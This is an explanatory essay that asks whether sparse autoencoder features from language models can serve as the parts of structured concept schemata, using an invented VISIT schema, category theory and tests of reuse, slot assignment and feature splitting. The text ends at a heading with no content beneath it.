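# Can sparse autoencoder features serve as the primitives of compositional concept schemata?

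## What are sparse dictionary features, and what is a concept schema?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network trained on the internal activity of another network, usually a language model, to break that activity into many simpler components called features. A good share of these features respond to something a person can name, such as a language or a topic. In psychology and early artificial intelligence, a schema is a structured concept with places that other concepts fill. For example, the concept of a restaurant meal has a place for the customer and another for the food. If concepts are schemata, features are an obvious candidate for the parts that make them up.

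### Activations and superposition

A language model turns each token of its input, a word or a piece of a word, into a list of numbers called an activation vector, which it recomputes at every layer. One can picture the vector as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number. Where each number is the output of one artificial neuron, a natural guess is that each neuron stands for one concept.

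The guess is mostly wrong. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a very small language model with a single layer of 512 such neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages that browsers send to web servers). Researchers call neurons like this one polysemantic.

A widely held explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons because each concept has its own direction in the space rather than its own axis. A 512-dimensional space fits only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but far more that are nearly at right angles. Concepts on these directions interfere slightly, which is tolerable as long as few of them are present at once. This is plausible for language, since most concepts are absent from most sentences.

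Bricken and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by building a network without superposition, but gave up because training on next-word prediction can favour polysemantic neurons even in very sparse networks. Suppose a model has a single on-off neuron and faces four equally common situations, A to D, each of which calls for a different next word. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly in a quarter of the cases and otherwise divides its guess equally among three words, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always has two words left to choose between, and the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron gives the lower loss even though the example involves no superposition. Bricken and colleagues therefore left the model as it was and looked for meaningful directions afterwards.

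### The linear representation hypothesis

Looking for directions presupposes that concepts have them. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that a network's activation vector is a weighted sum of fixed directions, one for each concept. If f(x) is the activation vector for an input x, then

f(x) = Σᵢ zᵢ(x) aᵢ

where aᵢ is the direction for concept i and zᵢ(x) is a number for how strongly that concept is present. For any one input nearly all the zᵢ are zero. The aᵢ are the model's hypothesised atoms, its own basic features, which nobody observes directly.

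Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) describe two further commitments of the hypothesis in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* A linear map should be able to read any concept's value from the vector, and simple linear arithmetic should be able to change that value. For example, adding a multiple of the "Tuesday" direction should make the vector more Tuesday-like. In its strict form, the hypothesis also implies that the "Tuesday" direction stays the same whatever else the sentence contains, which is attractive if we want reusable parts. Bhalla and colleagues think the hypothesis is too narrow, because many concepts appear to lie along curved shapes, of which a single straight direction is a special case.

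### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is an attempt to estimate the atoms from a large sample of activation vectors. It handles each vector h in three steps.

1. The encoder subtracts a bias b from h, multiplies the result by a matrix W and adds a second bias c. This gives one number for each feature in the dictionary.
2. A function called ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. In a common variant, TopK, only the k largest numbers survive and all the others become zero.
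3. The decoder multiplies each surviving number by the direction dᵢ of its feature, adds up the results and puts the bias b back.

In symbols, for the ReLU version:

ẑ = ReLU(W(h − b) + c)  and  ĥ = b + Σᵢ ẑᵢ dᵢ

Training adjusts the matrix, the biases and the directions so as to make the following loss small, on average, over the whole sample:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ ẑᵢ

The squared distance penalises poor reconstruction, the sum penalises activity, and the constant λ sets their relative weight. In the TopK variant, the limit k replaces the activity penalty. Each direction dᵢ has length 1, because otherwise training could make the activity penalty almost vanish by shrinking every ẑᵢ and lengthening every direction to match.

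To illustrate the arithmetic with invented numbers, suppose the activation vectors have two dimensions and the dictionary has three features: "Tuesday" with direction (1, 0), "guest" with (−0.6, 0.8) and "rain" with (−0.6, −0.8). The encoder uses the same three directions as its weights, the biases are zero and λ is 0.1.

If the text is only about Tuesday, at strength 2, then h = (2, 0). The encoder computes 2, −1.2 and −1.2, ReLU turns these into 2, 0 and 0, and the decoder returns (2, 0). The reconstruction is perfect even though three concepts share two dimensions, and the loss of 0.2 comes entirely from the activity penalty.

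If the text also mentions a guest, at strength 1, the vector becomes 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (1.4, 0.8). The encoder computes 1.4, −0.2 and −1.48. ReLU sets the two negative values to zero, which removes the guest and leaves only "Tuesday", at 1.4 instead of 2. The decoder returns (1.4, 0), so the squared error is 0.64 and the loss is 0.78. With the same dictionary, strengths of 2, 1 and 0 would rebuild the vector exactly, for a loss of 0.3, but the encoder's single pass does not produce them.

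Interference is far milder in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions than in two, but the difficulty remains. Finding the exact best sparse code for a given dictionary is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows an algorithm that solves the problem efficiently in general. Bricken and colleagues chose the weak one-pass encoder partly because it can handle very large samples, and partly because a stronger algorithm might recover features from the activations that the model itself cannot use, whereas an SAE's encoder closely resembles one of the model's own layers.

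"Towards Monosemanticity" trained sparse autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors, producing dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and studied a 4,096-feature dictionary in detail. The researchers chose these sizes, so the number of features is not a finding about the model. The choice matters because larger dictionaries often replace one broad feature with several narrower ones, which is called feature splitting.

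### Schemata in psychology and early AI

The schema entered modern psychology as an alternative to theories that built the mind from simple elements. The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett developed the idea in *Remembering* (1932), after experiments in which people tried to recall stories, figures and pictures. Their mistakes tended to make the material more regular and conventional, which suggested to him that people use organised knowledge to rebuild what they remember. Brewer and Nakamura's *The Nature and Functions of Schemas* (1984) quotes his description of a schema as "an active organization of past reactions, or of past experiences", and his view that the past works "as an organized mass rather than as a group of elements". Brewer and Nakamura contrast this view with British empiricism, which held that the mind consists of simple elements of a few basic types. A dictionary of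 features at first seems like a return to the empiricist view.

Bartlett said little about what he meant by "organized", and Brewer and Nakamura find that his official theory of recall doesn't explain how people remember specific details. When someone tries to remember an office they have seen once, general knowledge of offices explains why they recall a typewriter, and even why they may recall books that were not there. It cannot explain how they remember that the typewriter was an Underwood, so a workable schema also needs a way to store details of the particular case.

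In *A Framework for Representing Knowledge*, Minsky (1974) argued that the ingredients of most theories in psychology and artificial intelligence were "too minute, local, and unstructured" to explain common-sense thought. He proposed larger units called frames, which he placed in the tradition of Bartlett's schema. A frame represents a stereotyped situation, such as a child's birthday party, as a network of nodes and relations. The upper nodes hold whatever is always true of the situation. The lower nodes are slots, and each can carry conditions on its filler, such as that it must be a person or an object of sufficient value. More complex conditions relate the fillers of several slots. Slots normally come with default fillers, loosely attached so that better information can displace them. The fillers are usually smaller frames, so one schema can nest inside another.

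Psychologists applied the same idea to sequences of events, using the term "scripts". In an example from Bower and colleagues (1979), a short text set in a restaurant gives John the role of customer and lasagna the role of food. The reader supplies the rest of the script, including the waitress, the bill and the tip.

Minsky admitted that he wrote of conditions and fillers "as though it were obvious how they are attached and linked", when it was not. In a computer program, a pointer attaches them. It is much harder to say what could do so in a neural network.

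### Can units in a network make a schema?

In *Schemata and Sequential Thought Processes in PDP Models*, Rumelhart, Smolensky and colleagues took up that question for networks of simple units. They noted that many theorists had come to see the schema as the basic building block of our understanding of cognition, though nothing in these networks was called a schema. They rejected the easiest translation, which would make each schema a unit. Although a unit, like a schema, monitors its inputs and takes a value for how well they fit, it has no variables, defaults or internal structure, and it usually stands for something far smaller than a restaurant or a birthday party. The objection also applies to SAE features, since a feature that is active on every mention of a visit still has no slot for the guest.

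Their own proposal puts the schema in the connections. They chose 40 descriptors of rooms, such as oven, desk, bathtub and sofa, and asked two people to imagine offices, kitchens, bathrooms, bedrooms and living rooms and to judge which descriptors applied. With 16 judgments for each of five room types, this gave 80 descriptions. Each descriptor became a unit, and the weight between units i and j came from how often the two went together:

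wᵢⱼ = ln [ p(both present) p(both absent) / ( p(only i present) p(only j present) ) ]

The weight between two descriptors is positive if they tend to occur together, negative if they exclude each other and zero if they are independent. The experimenters then fixed one or two units on and let the others switch on and off until the network settled. With "oven" fixed on (and "ceiling", to indicate that the subject was rooms), the units that came on included sink, refrigerator, toaster, coffeepot and "small". Forty on-off units have 2⁴⁰ possible states, about a trillion, but from these starting points the network settled into only five, one for each type of room.

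The network also had something like slots. The five size descriptors, from "very small" to "very large", inhibited one another, so only one could stay on. Each type of room had its own default size, which also depended on what else was in the room. When the experimenters held both "bed" and "sofa" on, the network settled on a large bedroom with a fireplace. Rumelhart and colleagues concluded that "there is no representational object which is a schema". The network stores connection strengths, and schemata emerge from them as groups of units that switch on together. The demonstration is more an illustration than a test, since the data came from two people and the experimenters adjusted them slightly to bring out certain points. But it shows that defaults and mutual constraints can arise among units that individually have neither.

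The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou doubted that such networks had moved beyond the older way of thinking. In a chapter of *Frames, Fields, and Contrasts*, Barsalou (1992) contrasted frames with what he called feature lists. A feature list for "bird" includes feathers, wings, beak and flies. A list for "bachelor" might include adult, male, human and unmarried, but it omits that "adult" is a value of the attribute age and "unmarried" a value of marital status. A frame makes the attributes explicit, and adds the stable relations between them and the constraints that one attribute's value places on another's. Each of these components can have its own frame, so the structure repeats at every level. Barsalou also thought of frames as flexible and dependent on context, whereas earlier theorists had mostly made them rigid.

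Part of his evidence came from animal learning. An animal might learn that blue signals a reward and yellow does not, while shape makes no difference. Such learning can transfer to new values of the same attribute, in this case other colours, which suggests that the animal has learned about colour in general. People also use attributes to sort things, such as engine and transmission for cars, or fur and temperament for dogs.

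Barsalou counted connectionist networks (networks of simple units like those of Rumelhart and colleagues) as feature lists, even though their features excite and inhibit one another. On his view, the five size units are still five features, because nothing marks them as values of a single attribute, size, even though they compete. This disagreement matters for SAEs because a trained SAE yields directions and, for each input, a list of strengths, but no weights between features. If Rumelhart and colleagues are right, the schema lies in couplings that researchers would have to look for elsewhere in the model, and on Barsalou's view even those may not be enough. Petersen (2007) later turned frames of Barsalou's kind into directed graphs with labeled nodes and arcs, which are precise enough to yield definite requirements for a part.

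Schemata have often been loosely defined. Thorndyke and Yekovich (1979), in *A critique of schemata as a theory of human story memory*, objected that schema theory had so few constraints that it could accommodate many findings after the fact. Rumelhart and colleagues conceded that no explicit model had captured everything schemata were supposed to do. If the definition is that loose, almost any set of parts would qualify as a schema's primitives, so a fair test of sparse autoencoder features needs a schema with definite slots.

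### An invented example: the VISIT schema

VISIT is an invented schema with three slots, and the sentence "Mara visits Tom on Tuesday" fills all of them.

| Slot | What may fill it | Default | Filler in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | a person | none | Tom |
| Guest | a person other than the host | none | Mara |
| Day | a day of the week | Saturday | Tuesday |

One relation between the guest and host slots is that the guest goes to the host's home. A whole visit can also fill a slot in a larger schema, as in "Mara promised to visit Tom on Tuesday".

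Even a schema as small as VISIT has requirements that a set of features might not meet. Suppose that Tom receives guests only on weekdays. For Tuesday to qualify and Saturday not to, the model has to represent Tuesday as a weekday as well as under its own name. It would be a problem if a general "weekday" feature were inactive whenever a "Tuesday" feature was active. Next, suppose that Mara comes back two days later. The new filler is Thursday, which follows from the order of the days. That order repeats each week, so two days after Saturday is Monday. Seven unconnected labels for the days would not contain it. Finally, "Tom visits Mara on Tuesday" has the same fillers as the original sentence but describes a different event, because the visitor and the host have switched.

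### Why features look like candidate parts

The case for features rests first on their interpretability. Bricken and colleagues set three conditions for a useful decomposition: a person can describe the inputs that activate each feature, the feature's effect on later computation matches that description, and the features together account for a significant part of what the layer does. They argued that the typical feature in the dictionary they studied is interpretable, and that several features are causal units that don't correspond to any single neuron. They also described features that work together in systems resembling simple automata, which hints at structure between features.

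Features can also be added together, so a small dictionary can express many combinations. A dictionary with one feature for each of a thousand people and seven days needs 1,007 directions. Sums of two people and a day can then express about 3.5 million combinations, most of which may never have occurred in training. Schema parts should have this kind of productivity. But VISIT allows about 7 million different events with the same people and days, because either person in each pair can be the host. The order of addition doesn't change the result, so Mara's visit to Tom and Tom's visit to Mara have the same sum. Separate features for each person in each role would distinguish the two visits, but Mara the guest and Mara the host would then be two unrelated parts.

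The training objective does not prevent such outcomes. It rewards accurate reconstruction and low activity, and has no term for slots, constraints or reuse in new combinations. It can even discourage reuse. Suppose "visit" and "Tuesday" lie at right angles and each is present at strength 1. Two separate features then incur an activity penalty of 2λ. A single composite feature for Tuesday visits, pointing halfway between them, reconstructs the same vector at strength √2, with a penalty of about 1.41λ. If a combination is frequent enough to justify its own feature in the dictionary, using the composite therefore gives a lower loss.

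Primitives can be symbols on a learned graph instead of directions. *Hidden Schema Networks* (Sánchez, Conrads and colleagues, 2022) used such symbols as primitives for a language model. A schema was a sequence of connected symbols, and the connections were part of the representation from the start.

Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models really consist of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, though they thought that finding similar features in different models supported the first view. Bhalla and colleagues add that an SAE that reconstructs activations well must preserve their geometry, but need not organise it in a usable way. An SAE could therefore reconstruct the activation vector of every sentence about a visit almost perfectly and still split those vectors into features that match none of the three slots.

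## What must something do to be a primitive of a schema?

A primitive is a part that an account of schemata does not break down further, and accounts differ on which parts these are. In several recent mathematical accounts, the primitives are types, such as person or day, and processes that take inputs of some types and produce outputs of others. A process with typed inputs is close to a schema with slots. These accounts usually use category theory, a branch of mathematics about how processes combine.

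### Objects, arrows and functors

A category consists of objects and arrows from one object to another. *Radically Compositional Cognitive Concepts* (St Clere Smithe, 2019) gives two basic rules. An arrow f from x to y and an arrow g from y to z always have a composite g ∘ f from x to z, and every object has an identity arrow, which changes nothing.

The days in the VISIT schema are an example. Let Day and Answer be objects, where Answer has the values yes and no. Let "later" be an arrow from Day to Day that moves two days forward, and let "weekday" be an arrow from Day to Answer. The composite weekday ∘ later takes a day and gives whether the day two days later is a weekday. The opposite order, later ∘ weekday, does not exist, because "weekday" outputs an answer and "later" takes a day as input. Types therefore rule out some combinations before anyone gives them a meaning.

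VISIT has three slots, so its arrow needs three inputs side by side. A monoidal category allows this, with the symbol ⊗ for placing things in parallel:

visit: Person ⊗ Person ⊗ Day → Event

A particular filler, such as Mara, is an arrow with no input that leads to Person. If the first place is for the guest and the second for the host, the sentence "Mara visits Tom on Tuesday" becomes visit ∘ (Mara ⊗ Tom ⊗ Tuesday). Swapping Mara and Tom gives a different composite. Nesting also works, because an arrow for "promise" can take a person and an event as its inputs. Both places in "visit" accept any person, so the types alone allow Mara to visit herself, and a constraint between two fillers needs an extra rule.

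A functor translates one category into another while preserving identities and composition. Suppose a functor sends the days Monday through Sunday to the numbers 0 through 6, and sends "two days later" to the rule "add 2, and subtract 7 if the result is above 6". Saturday is 5, which the rule turns into 0, so two days after Saturday is Monday. Because the functor preserves composition, taking "two days later" twice and translating the result must give the same answer as translating "two days later" and applying the rule twice. Linguists have long used functors to translate a category of grammar into a category of meanings.

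### Compositional models

Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI*, describe AI models in the same way. They draw a model as a string diagram, in which wires stand for objects and boxes for arrows, and add a functor that gives every wire and box a concrete implementation. In a neural network, for example, a wire receives a number of dimensions and a box receives a function that the network has learned. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, write such a compositional model as

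M = (D, S, C, ·)

D is the diagram from the model's input to its output. S is the syntax, the category of all diagrams one can build from the same wires and boxes. C is the semantics, a category of concrete things such as functions or matrices. The functor · maps S to C, sending the box "visit" to whatever function implements it.

Nearly any model fits this form, so fitting it doesn't make a model understandable. Tull and colleagues note that one can draw a transformer, the usual architecture of language models, as a string diagram, but that its internal components typically have no meaning known in advance. They therefore treat interpretation as a two-part addition to the model. The abstract interpretation assigns meanings to wires and boxes, such as brightness to a certain wire. The concrete interpretation assigns meanings to values, such as dark to 0 and bright to 1 on that wire. For VISIT,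 the abstract interpretation would identify one wire as the guest, and the concrete one would identify a particular vector on that wire as Mara.

Gauderis and colleagues require the two to agree. If H is a collection of human terms, I_S the interpretation of the syntax and I_C the interpretation of the semantics, then

I_S = I_C ∘ ·

The explanation of a part based on its place in the diagram must match the explanation based on what its implementation does. Suppose a researcher labels a box "host" because of its position, but its implementation responds to whichever person the sentence mentions second. The label is right for "Mara visits Tom" but wrong for "Tom gets a visit from Mara". The opposite mistake is to look only at behaviour, which gives the same explanation to two models that compute the same function by different mechanisms. A feature's label risks this mistake if it is based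 only on the inputs that activate the feature, because those inputs do not determine how later layers use it.

Agreement alone is too easy to achieve, because the label "a mathematical function" fits every box in every diagram. Gauderis and colleagues therefore add a condition called compositional faithfulness, which requires that each part's function can be rebuilt from its explanation with an error no larger than a chosen tolerance. For a feature, the explanation would have to let us recover when it is active, how strongly, and what it then adds to the activation vector, which a short phrase like "active on Tuesday" will rarely do.

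### Description length

The same function can have many diagrams, and each diagram proposes different parts. Gauderis and colleagues choose between them by description length, the number of bits needed to write the model down:

L_rep(M) = L(D) + Σ_f L(f)

The first term is the penalty for the wiring, and the second is the sum of the penalties for all the boxes. Dividing a large box into small ones usually lowers the second term but raises the first.

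Their worked example is a linear classifier that takes 64 numbers and gives scores for two animals and two colours. Each weight takes 8 bits, and each box or wire takes 16. The most basic diagram has a single box with 4 × 64 = 256 weights. Another diagram first reduces 32 of the inputs to four numbers. An animal box takes these four as input, and a colour box takes the same four plus the other 32 inputs. In the last diagram, the colour box takes only those 32 inputs.

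| Diagram | Boxes and wires | Weights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 3 × 16 = 48 bits | 256 × 8 = 2,048 bits | 2,096 bits |
| Colour box also reads the animal numbers | 10 × 16 = 160 bits | 208 × 8 = 1,664 bits | 1,824 bits |
| Colour and animal separate | 9 × 16 = 144 bits | 200 × 8 = 1,600 bits | 1,744 bits |

Separating colour from animal removes one wire and eight weights, which saves 80 bits. It leaves the function unchanged only if those eight weights had no effect. In that case, the shortest description has one part for the animal and one for the colour, which is also how a person would divide the task.

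Gauderis and colleagues remark that their constants matter less than the direction of the change. That holds for the last step, from the entangled version to the separate one, because the separate version has fewer wires and fewer weights. But the comparison with the single box does depend on the constants. At 80 bits for each box or wire, the total would be 2,288 bits for the single box, 2,464 for the entangled version and 2,320 for the separate one, so the single box would have the lowest total. Whether a concept counts as one part or several can thus depend on how many bits we assign to the wiring.

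Description length still has an advantage over the loss that trains an SAE, because it counts the bits needed to store the dictionary. The training loss ignores dictionary size and can favour a composite feature for "Tuesday visit" over separate features for the day and the event. Suppose there are seven days and ten kinds of event, and each direction has 512 numbers at 8 bits each. Separate features need 17 directions, or 69,632 bits, while composite features need 70 directions, or 286,720 bits. Counting these bits favours reuse here.

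The shortest description may still be hard to understand. Gauderis and colleagues also count the bits needed to explain what the parts mean, and show that compression improves the whole explanation only if it saves at least as many bits as it adds to explaining the parts. They can guarantee this if the code assigns shorter descriptions to models that are easier to interpret, but that assumes much of what we want to find out. They still expect compression to help because they conjecture that people can understand most of the important behaviour of an intelligent system. The work is theoretical, with no experiments on trained models.

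### Where sparse dictionaries belong

Gauderis and colleagues use the term refinement for replacing one diagram with another that has the same semantics. They sort the main methods for analysing neural networks into five levels by how closely the new diagram must follow the old one.

| Level | Example | What the new diagram must match | What the method cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, post hoc | saliency maps, which highlight influential inputs | no new diagram | the mechanism behind the output |
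| 1, architectural | attention heads | the model's own layout | units that cross its components or lie inside one |
| 2, piecewise | transcoders | each component separately | regularities that span several components |
| 3, global | attribution graphs | only the behaviour of the whole | which original component a part belongs to, without further assumptions |
| 4, intrinsic | transformers trained with most weights at zero | nothing | the workings of an existing model |

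A transcoder is a sparse network, much like an SAE, that predicts a layer's output from its input. The table doesn't include SAEs, but Gauderis and colleagues elsewhere describe the SAE dictionaries of Bricken and colleagues as piecewise substitution, which puts those dictionaries at the same level as transcoders.

A transcoder replaces a box, whereas an SAE is trained to reconstruct the vector on a wire, so it gives us a vocabulary for what the wire carries but no account of the boxes at either end. If the features on a wire are "Mara", "Tom" and "Tuesday", the arrow that combines them into a visit is somewhere else in the model. The limit on piecewise methods also applies. If the model settles a visit's guest in one layer and its day in another, the visit would span components, and a dictionary for either layer would contain only part of it.

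### Schemata as typed maps

*Towards Schema-based Learning from a Category-Theoretic Perspective*, a working paper by de los Riscos, Corbacho and Arbib (2026), describes an agent made entirely of schemata. The type of each schema is determined by its input space and its output space. A perceptual schema goes from sensors to observations, and a motor schema goes from decisions to the devices that carry them out. A goal schema takes an observation and a decision and returns a number. Predictive schemata infer some variables from others. VISIT could be a predictive schema that takes a guest, a host and a day and predicts where the guest will be.

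The framework separates a schema from its realisation. In the syntactic layer a schema is only an object with a type. The next layer adds a representation language, such as neural networks or symbolic rules, together with particular parameter values. In the semantic layer the schema becomes a map from each input to a probability distribution over outputs. Two such maps can follow one another if the outputs of the first are the inputs of the second. When there are finitely many possibilities, the rule is

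P(z | x) = Σ_y P(z | y) P(y | x)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that on a Tuesday visit Mara is at Tom's home with probability 0.9 and in a café with probability 0.1, and that she has dinner with probability 0.8 if she is at his home and 0.3 if she is in the café. The combined schema predicts dinner with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75.

Other operations act on schemata instead of data. One operator abstracts a general schema from two specific ones, which remain special cases of it. For example, "visit" and "phone call" might be special cases of "contact". Another operator makes a schema active only when certain other schemata meet a condition, which could represent Tom's rule of receiving guests only on weekdays. The framework can chain these operators or apply them in parallel to separate sets of schemata. Composition therefore occurs both between the probabilistic maps and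 between the operations that build and revise schemata.

On this account, even the smallest parts have typed inputs and outputs. SAE features lack such types. Every feature in a dictionary reads an activation vector and contributes to one of the same size, so a feature for a day has the same form as a feature for a person. Features might serve as a schema's input and output values, but the schema itself would need something more.

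Nobody has yet shown that an agent can learn schemata of this kind or that a language model contains them. de los Riscos and colleagues present a research programme, and their list of unfinished work includes the definition of abstract schemata and proofs of the laws the operators should obey. The conclusion still contains template text. Their most developed result concerns value iteration, a standard algorithm that repeatedly improves its estimates of how good each situation is. They show that their "update" operator reproduces the algorithm's usual step when the estimates are stored in finite tables, and convergence then follows from a known theorem. This shows that an existing algorithm fits the notation. The result also conflicts with one of the stated laws, that applying the same update twice has no further effect, because value iteration would then always finish after one step.

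### Concepts as regions

In the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors's theory of conceptual spaces, a concept is a region, rather than a direction or a map, in a space whose dimensions are qualities. St Clere Smithe's example is a banana, with dimensions for colour, texture and taste, where 1 means soft on the texture scale and sweet on the taste scale. A short story in which the banana goes from raw to ripe to spoiled is a path through this space. The regions are convex, so anything between two members of a concept is also a member. If bananas with softness 0.5 and 0.8 both count as ripe and are otherwise alike, one with softness 0.6 counts too.

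Unlike a bare label, a region lets a schema represent which cases are typical, which are similar and which lie between others. Its dimensions also resemble Barsalou's attributes, since "soft" and "hard" are positions on one scale rather than two unrelated features. Tull and colleagues include conceptual space models among the models whose components come with meanings.

SAE features define regions of their own. In the ReLU version, a feature is active wherever a weighted sum of the activations exceeds a threshold, so its region is everything on one side of a flat boundary. This region is convex but has only one edge. On a softness scale, a feature that becomes active at 0.5 remains active at 1, where the banana has spoiled. Marking off the range from 0.5 to 0.8 takes a second boundary and some way of combining the two. A language model could avoid this problem by representing the scale as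 a curve in its activation space, so that intermediate softness has its own direction. The whole curve would then represent softness, rather than any single direction.

### Five tests for a candidate part

These accounts start from different primitives but set similar requirements for them. Five of these requirements are specific enough to test on a set of features.

| Test | A part passes if | A failure in VISIT |
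|---|---|---|
| Stable identity | it reappears when someone finds the parts again | one dictionary has a "Tuesday" feature and the next has none |
| Same contribution | it adds the same thing in every context | "Mara" has unrelated features in visits and in phone calls |
| Internal relations | its values keep their order, distance or grouping | nothing connects Saturday with the Monday that follows |
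| Recombination | it works in combinations that are new to the model | Mara cannot be the guest of someone she has never visited |
| Slot assignment | the whole shows which slot it fills | Mara's visit to Tom looks the same as Tom's visit to Mara |

The working paper on schema-based learning includes stable identity among its goals, under the name consistency. Distinct schemata should not collapse into one when the agent applies its operators to them, or the agent could no longer tell those concepts apart. The framework also lets a schema move from one representation language to another and remain the same schema. The nearest equivalent for features is to train a second SAE on the same model, with a different random initialization or dictionary size, and check whether the same features appear. A feature that appears in only one of the dictionaries may reflect how that SAE was set up more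 than how the model works.

In *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models*, Duneau (2025) gives a precise version of the demand that a part make the same contribution wherever it appears. Her models use the DisCoCirc framework, in which words are boxes, grammar determines how they are wired together, and people, objects and locations have wires of different types. Such a model is local if the meaning of an expression does not depend on the larger expression around it. Belief reports make locality difficult to achieve. "Green" and "reflects light in the 550 nanometer range" may pick out the same things, but Mary can believe that grass is green without believing that it reflects light in that range. An extra atom for what "green" means to Mary can restore locality, but each such repair adds a part. The same repair would give Mara one feature as a guest and another as a host.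 It therefore makes sense to measure locality by degree, according to how many copies of a part the account needs.

The test for internal relations comes from conceptual spaces, because a position on a scale has neighbours and distances that a name lacks. In category theory terms, Day needs arrows from itself to itself, such as "two days later", and each arrow should work for all seven days. Seven separate rules, one for each starting day, would give correct answers but would not show that the days form a series.

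In *Sheaving*, Phillips (2019) illustrates recombination with a pack of cards. Someone who knows the 13 ranks and four suits as separate dimensions can represent all 52 cards, including those they have never seen, whereas someone who has learned a few cards as unanalysed wholes can represent only those few. Phillips had used the same contrast to model an experiment in which people learned to match pairs of letters with coloured shapes. He treated those who failed to generalise as having learned each pairing whole.

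Duneau turns recombination into a measurement. One takes the sentences on which a model was trained, exchanges parts of matching type to produce new sentences, and compares the model's accuracy on the two sets. For tasks with two possible answers, her score is

(1 − 2 × drop in accuracy) × accuracy on the original set

A model with 95 percent accuracy on the original sentences and 80 percent on the new ones scores (1 − 0.3) × 0.95 = 0.665. Duneau also borrows Hadley's earlier distinction between weaker and stronger recombination. In the weaker kind, Mara has already been a guest and now visits someone new. In the stronger kind, she has only ever been a host and now appears as a guest, which is harder because her role is also new.

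The best-known example of slot assignment in this literature is the difference between "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John". Phillips explains how assignment can work without symbols in a fixed order, using the visual problem of telling a red square and a blue triangle from a red triangle and a blue square. If one table lists colours by location and another lists shapes by location, joining them on location pairs red with square and blue with triangle. Without the location column, the two colours and two shapes allow four pairings, with no way to tell which are right. A visit needs a similar column for roles, which pairs Mara with guest and Tom with host. A plain sum of features for Mara, Tom and Tuesday doesn't record these roles.

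A set of features can pass one of these tests in a way that makes it fail another. A single feature for "Mara visits Tom on Tuesday" captures who visits whom but can't be reused for any other visit. Separate features for Mara, Tom, visiting and Tuesday can be reused, but they don't show who visits whom. Doing well on one test is therefore weak evidence that features can serve as primitives, unless the same features also do well on the other.

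None of the tests requires a part to be visible as a separate symbol. Phillips points out that the numbers 1 to 52 can represent the cards as well as pairs of symbols can, if functions can recover the rank and the suit. If we number the cards suit by suit, with hearts last and aces high, the queen of hearts is card 50. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 13 gives 3 with remainder 10, which identifies the fourth suit and the eleventh rank. This makes it harder to judge whether a feature is a primitive. A "weekday" feature that does not activate on Tuesdays need not harm the model if a later layer can work out from the "Tuesday" feature that the day is a weekday. But the concept of a weekday would then depend on that later computation rather than on the "weekday" feature.

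### Do schemata need atoms?

Anyone searching for primitives assumes that analysis stops somewhere. Barsalou thought it might not, because any component of a frame can have a frame of its own. For example, Tuesday fills the day slot of VISIT, but it also has attributes, such as its position in the week and whether people work on it. Position in turn has a structure that includes an order and a starting point. One could continue this way without ever reaching a part that has no structure.

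The mathematical accounts are compatible with much of this view. Duneau defines compositionality in terms of basic atoms, but always relative to a chosen set of rules, so different rules can have different atoms. Gauderis and colleagues say that features and mechanisms differ mainly in how far one can decompose them. They look for the level of detail that gives the shortest description, which can exist even if every part in it could be divided further.

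Barsalou's objection does not affect the tests for recombination, slot assignment, or internal relations. Thirteen ranks combine with four suits whether or not a rank has parts of its own, and Mara has to fill the guest slot however complex the concept of Mara may be. Barsalou himself criticized feature lists for leaving out internal relations.

We have to weaken the requirement of stable identity. If there is no lowest level, we cannot expect ever larger dictionaries to converge on one final list of atoms. We can still expect a part to reappear at a given level of detail, and a definite relation between levels. A refinement in the sense of Gauderis and colleagues provides such a relation by mapping each part of the old diagram to an arrangement of parts in the new one. If a "weekday" feature splits into five features for Monday to Friday, the split is harmless as long as the five together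 can replace the original. It is more serious if some weekdays are no longer covered or if the new features combine weekdays with other things.

The demand that a primitive contribute the same thing in every context is the most open to challenge, because Barsalou also held that frames change with context. A visit to a friend and a visit to a patient in hospital may differ in what the visitor brings, how long they stay and who else is present. A defender of reusable parts can reply that context changes "visit" according to a reusable rule, such as one that assigns different default fillers to different places. This reply can be tested, because the rule should also work for kinds of visit that weren't used to find it. If every context needs its own version of "visit", there is no common part for the schema to reuse.

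## Does feature splitting show that there are no basic features?

If "Tuesday" is a basic part of the model, a second SAE trained on the same model should find it again. When researchers enlarge the dictionary, or change only the random seed that sets the SAE's initial weights, many features reappear but many do not. That could mean the model has no basic features, or only that SAEs are a poor way to find them.

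### One feature becomes three

Bricken and colleagues described feature splitting in 2023. Their main example was base64, which encodes arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Their 512-feature dictionary had one base64 feature, which seemed to be active on all such text. The 4,096-feature dictionary had three. One responded mostly to letters and another mostly to digits. The third was harder to identify, but its strong response to the token "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces, led the researchers to find that it was active on base64 that encodes ordinary text. Together the three seemed to cover what the single feature had covered. A dictionary of 16,384 features had many more base64 features.

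These divisions can reflect real differences in what the model predicts. Two digits in a row usually form a single token, so a single-digit token is rarely followed by another digit. The digit feature therefore gives digits much less weight as the next token than the letter feature does.

Feature splitting makes it hard to give a fixed list of parts, because the list depends on the dictionary size the researcher chose. It is unclear whether "base64" is a part, or "digits in base64", or something narrower still. The features also don't form a tree in which every narrow feature belongs to one broad feature. Bricken and colleagues found that features in one dictionary can both split and merge to form those in the next.

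They nevertheless conjectured that there is an ideal set of "true features", which an unlimited dictionary would return. Many of these would lie in tight clusters of similar directions, and a small dictionary would cover each cluster with one broad feature. On this view, a small dictionary summarizes a large one, and choosing the right size matters less than it seems.

### SAE stitching

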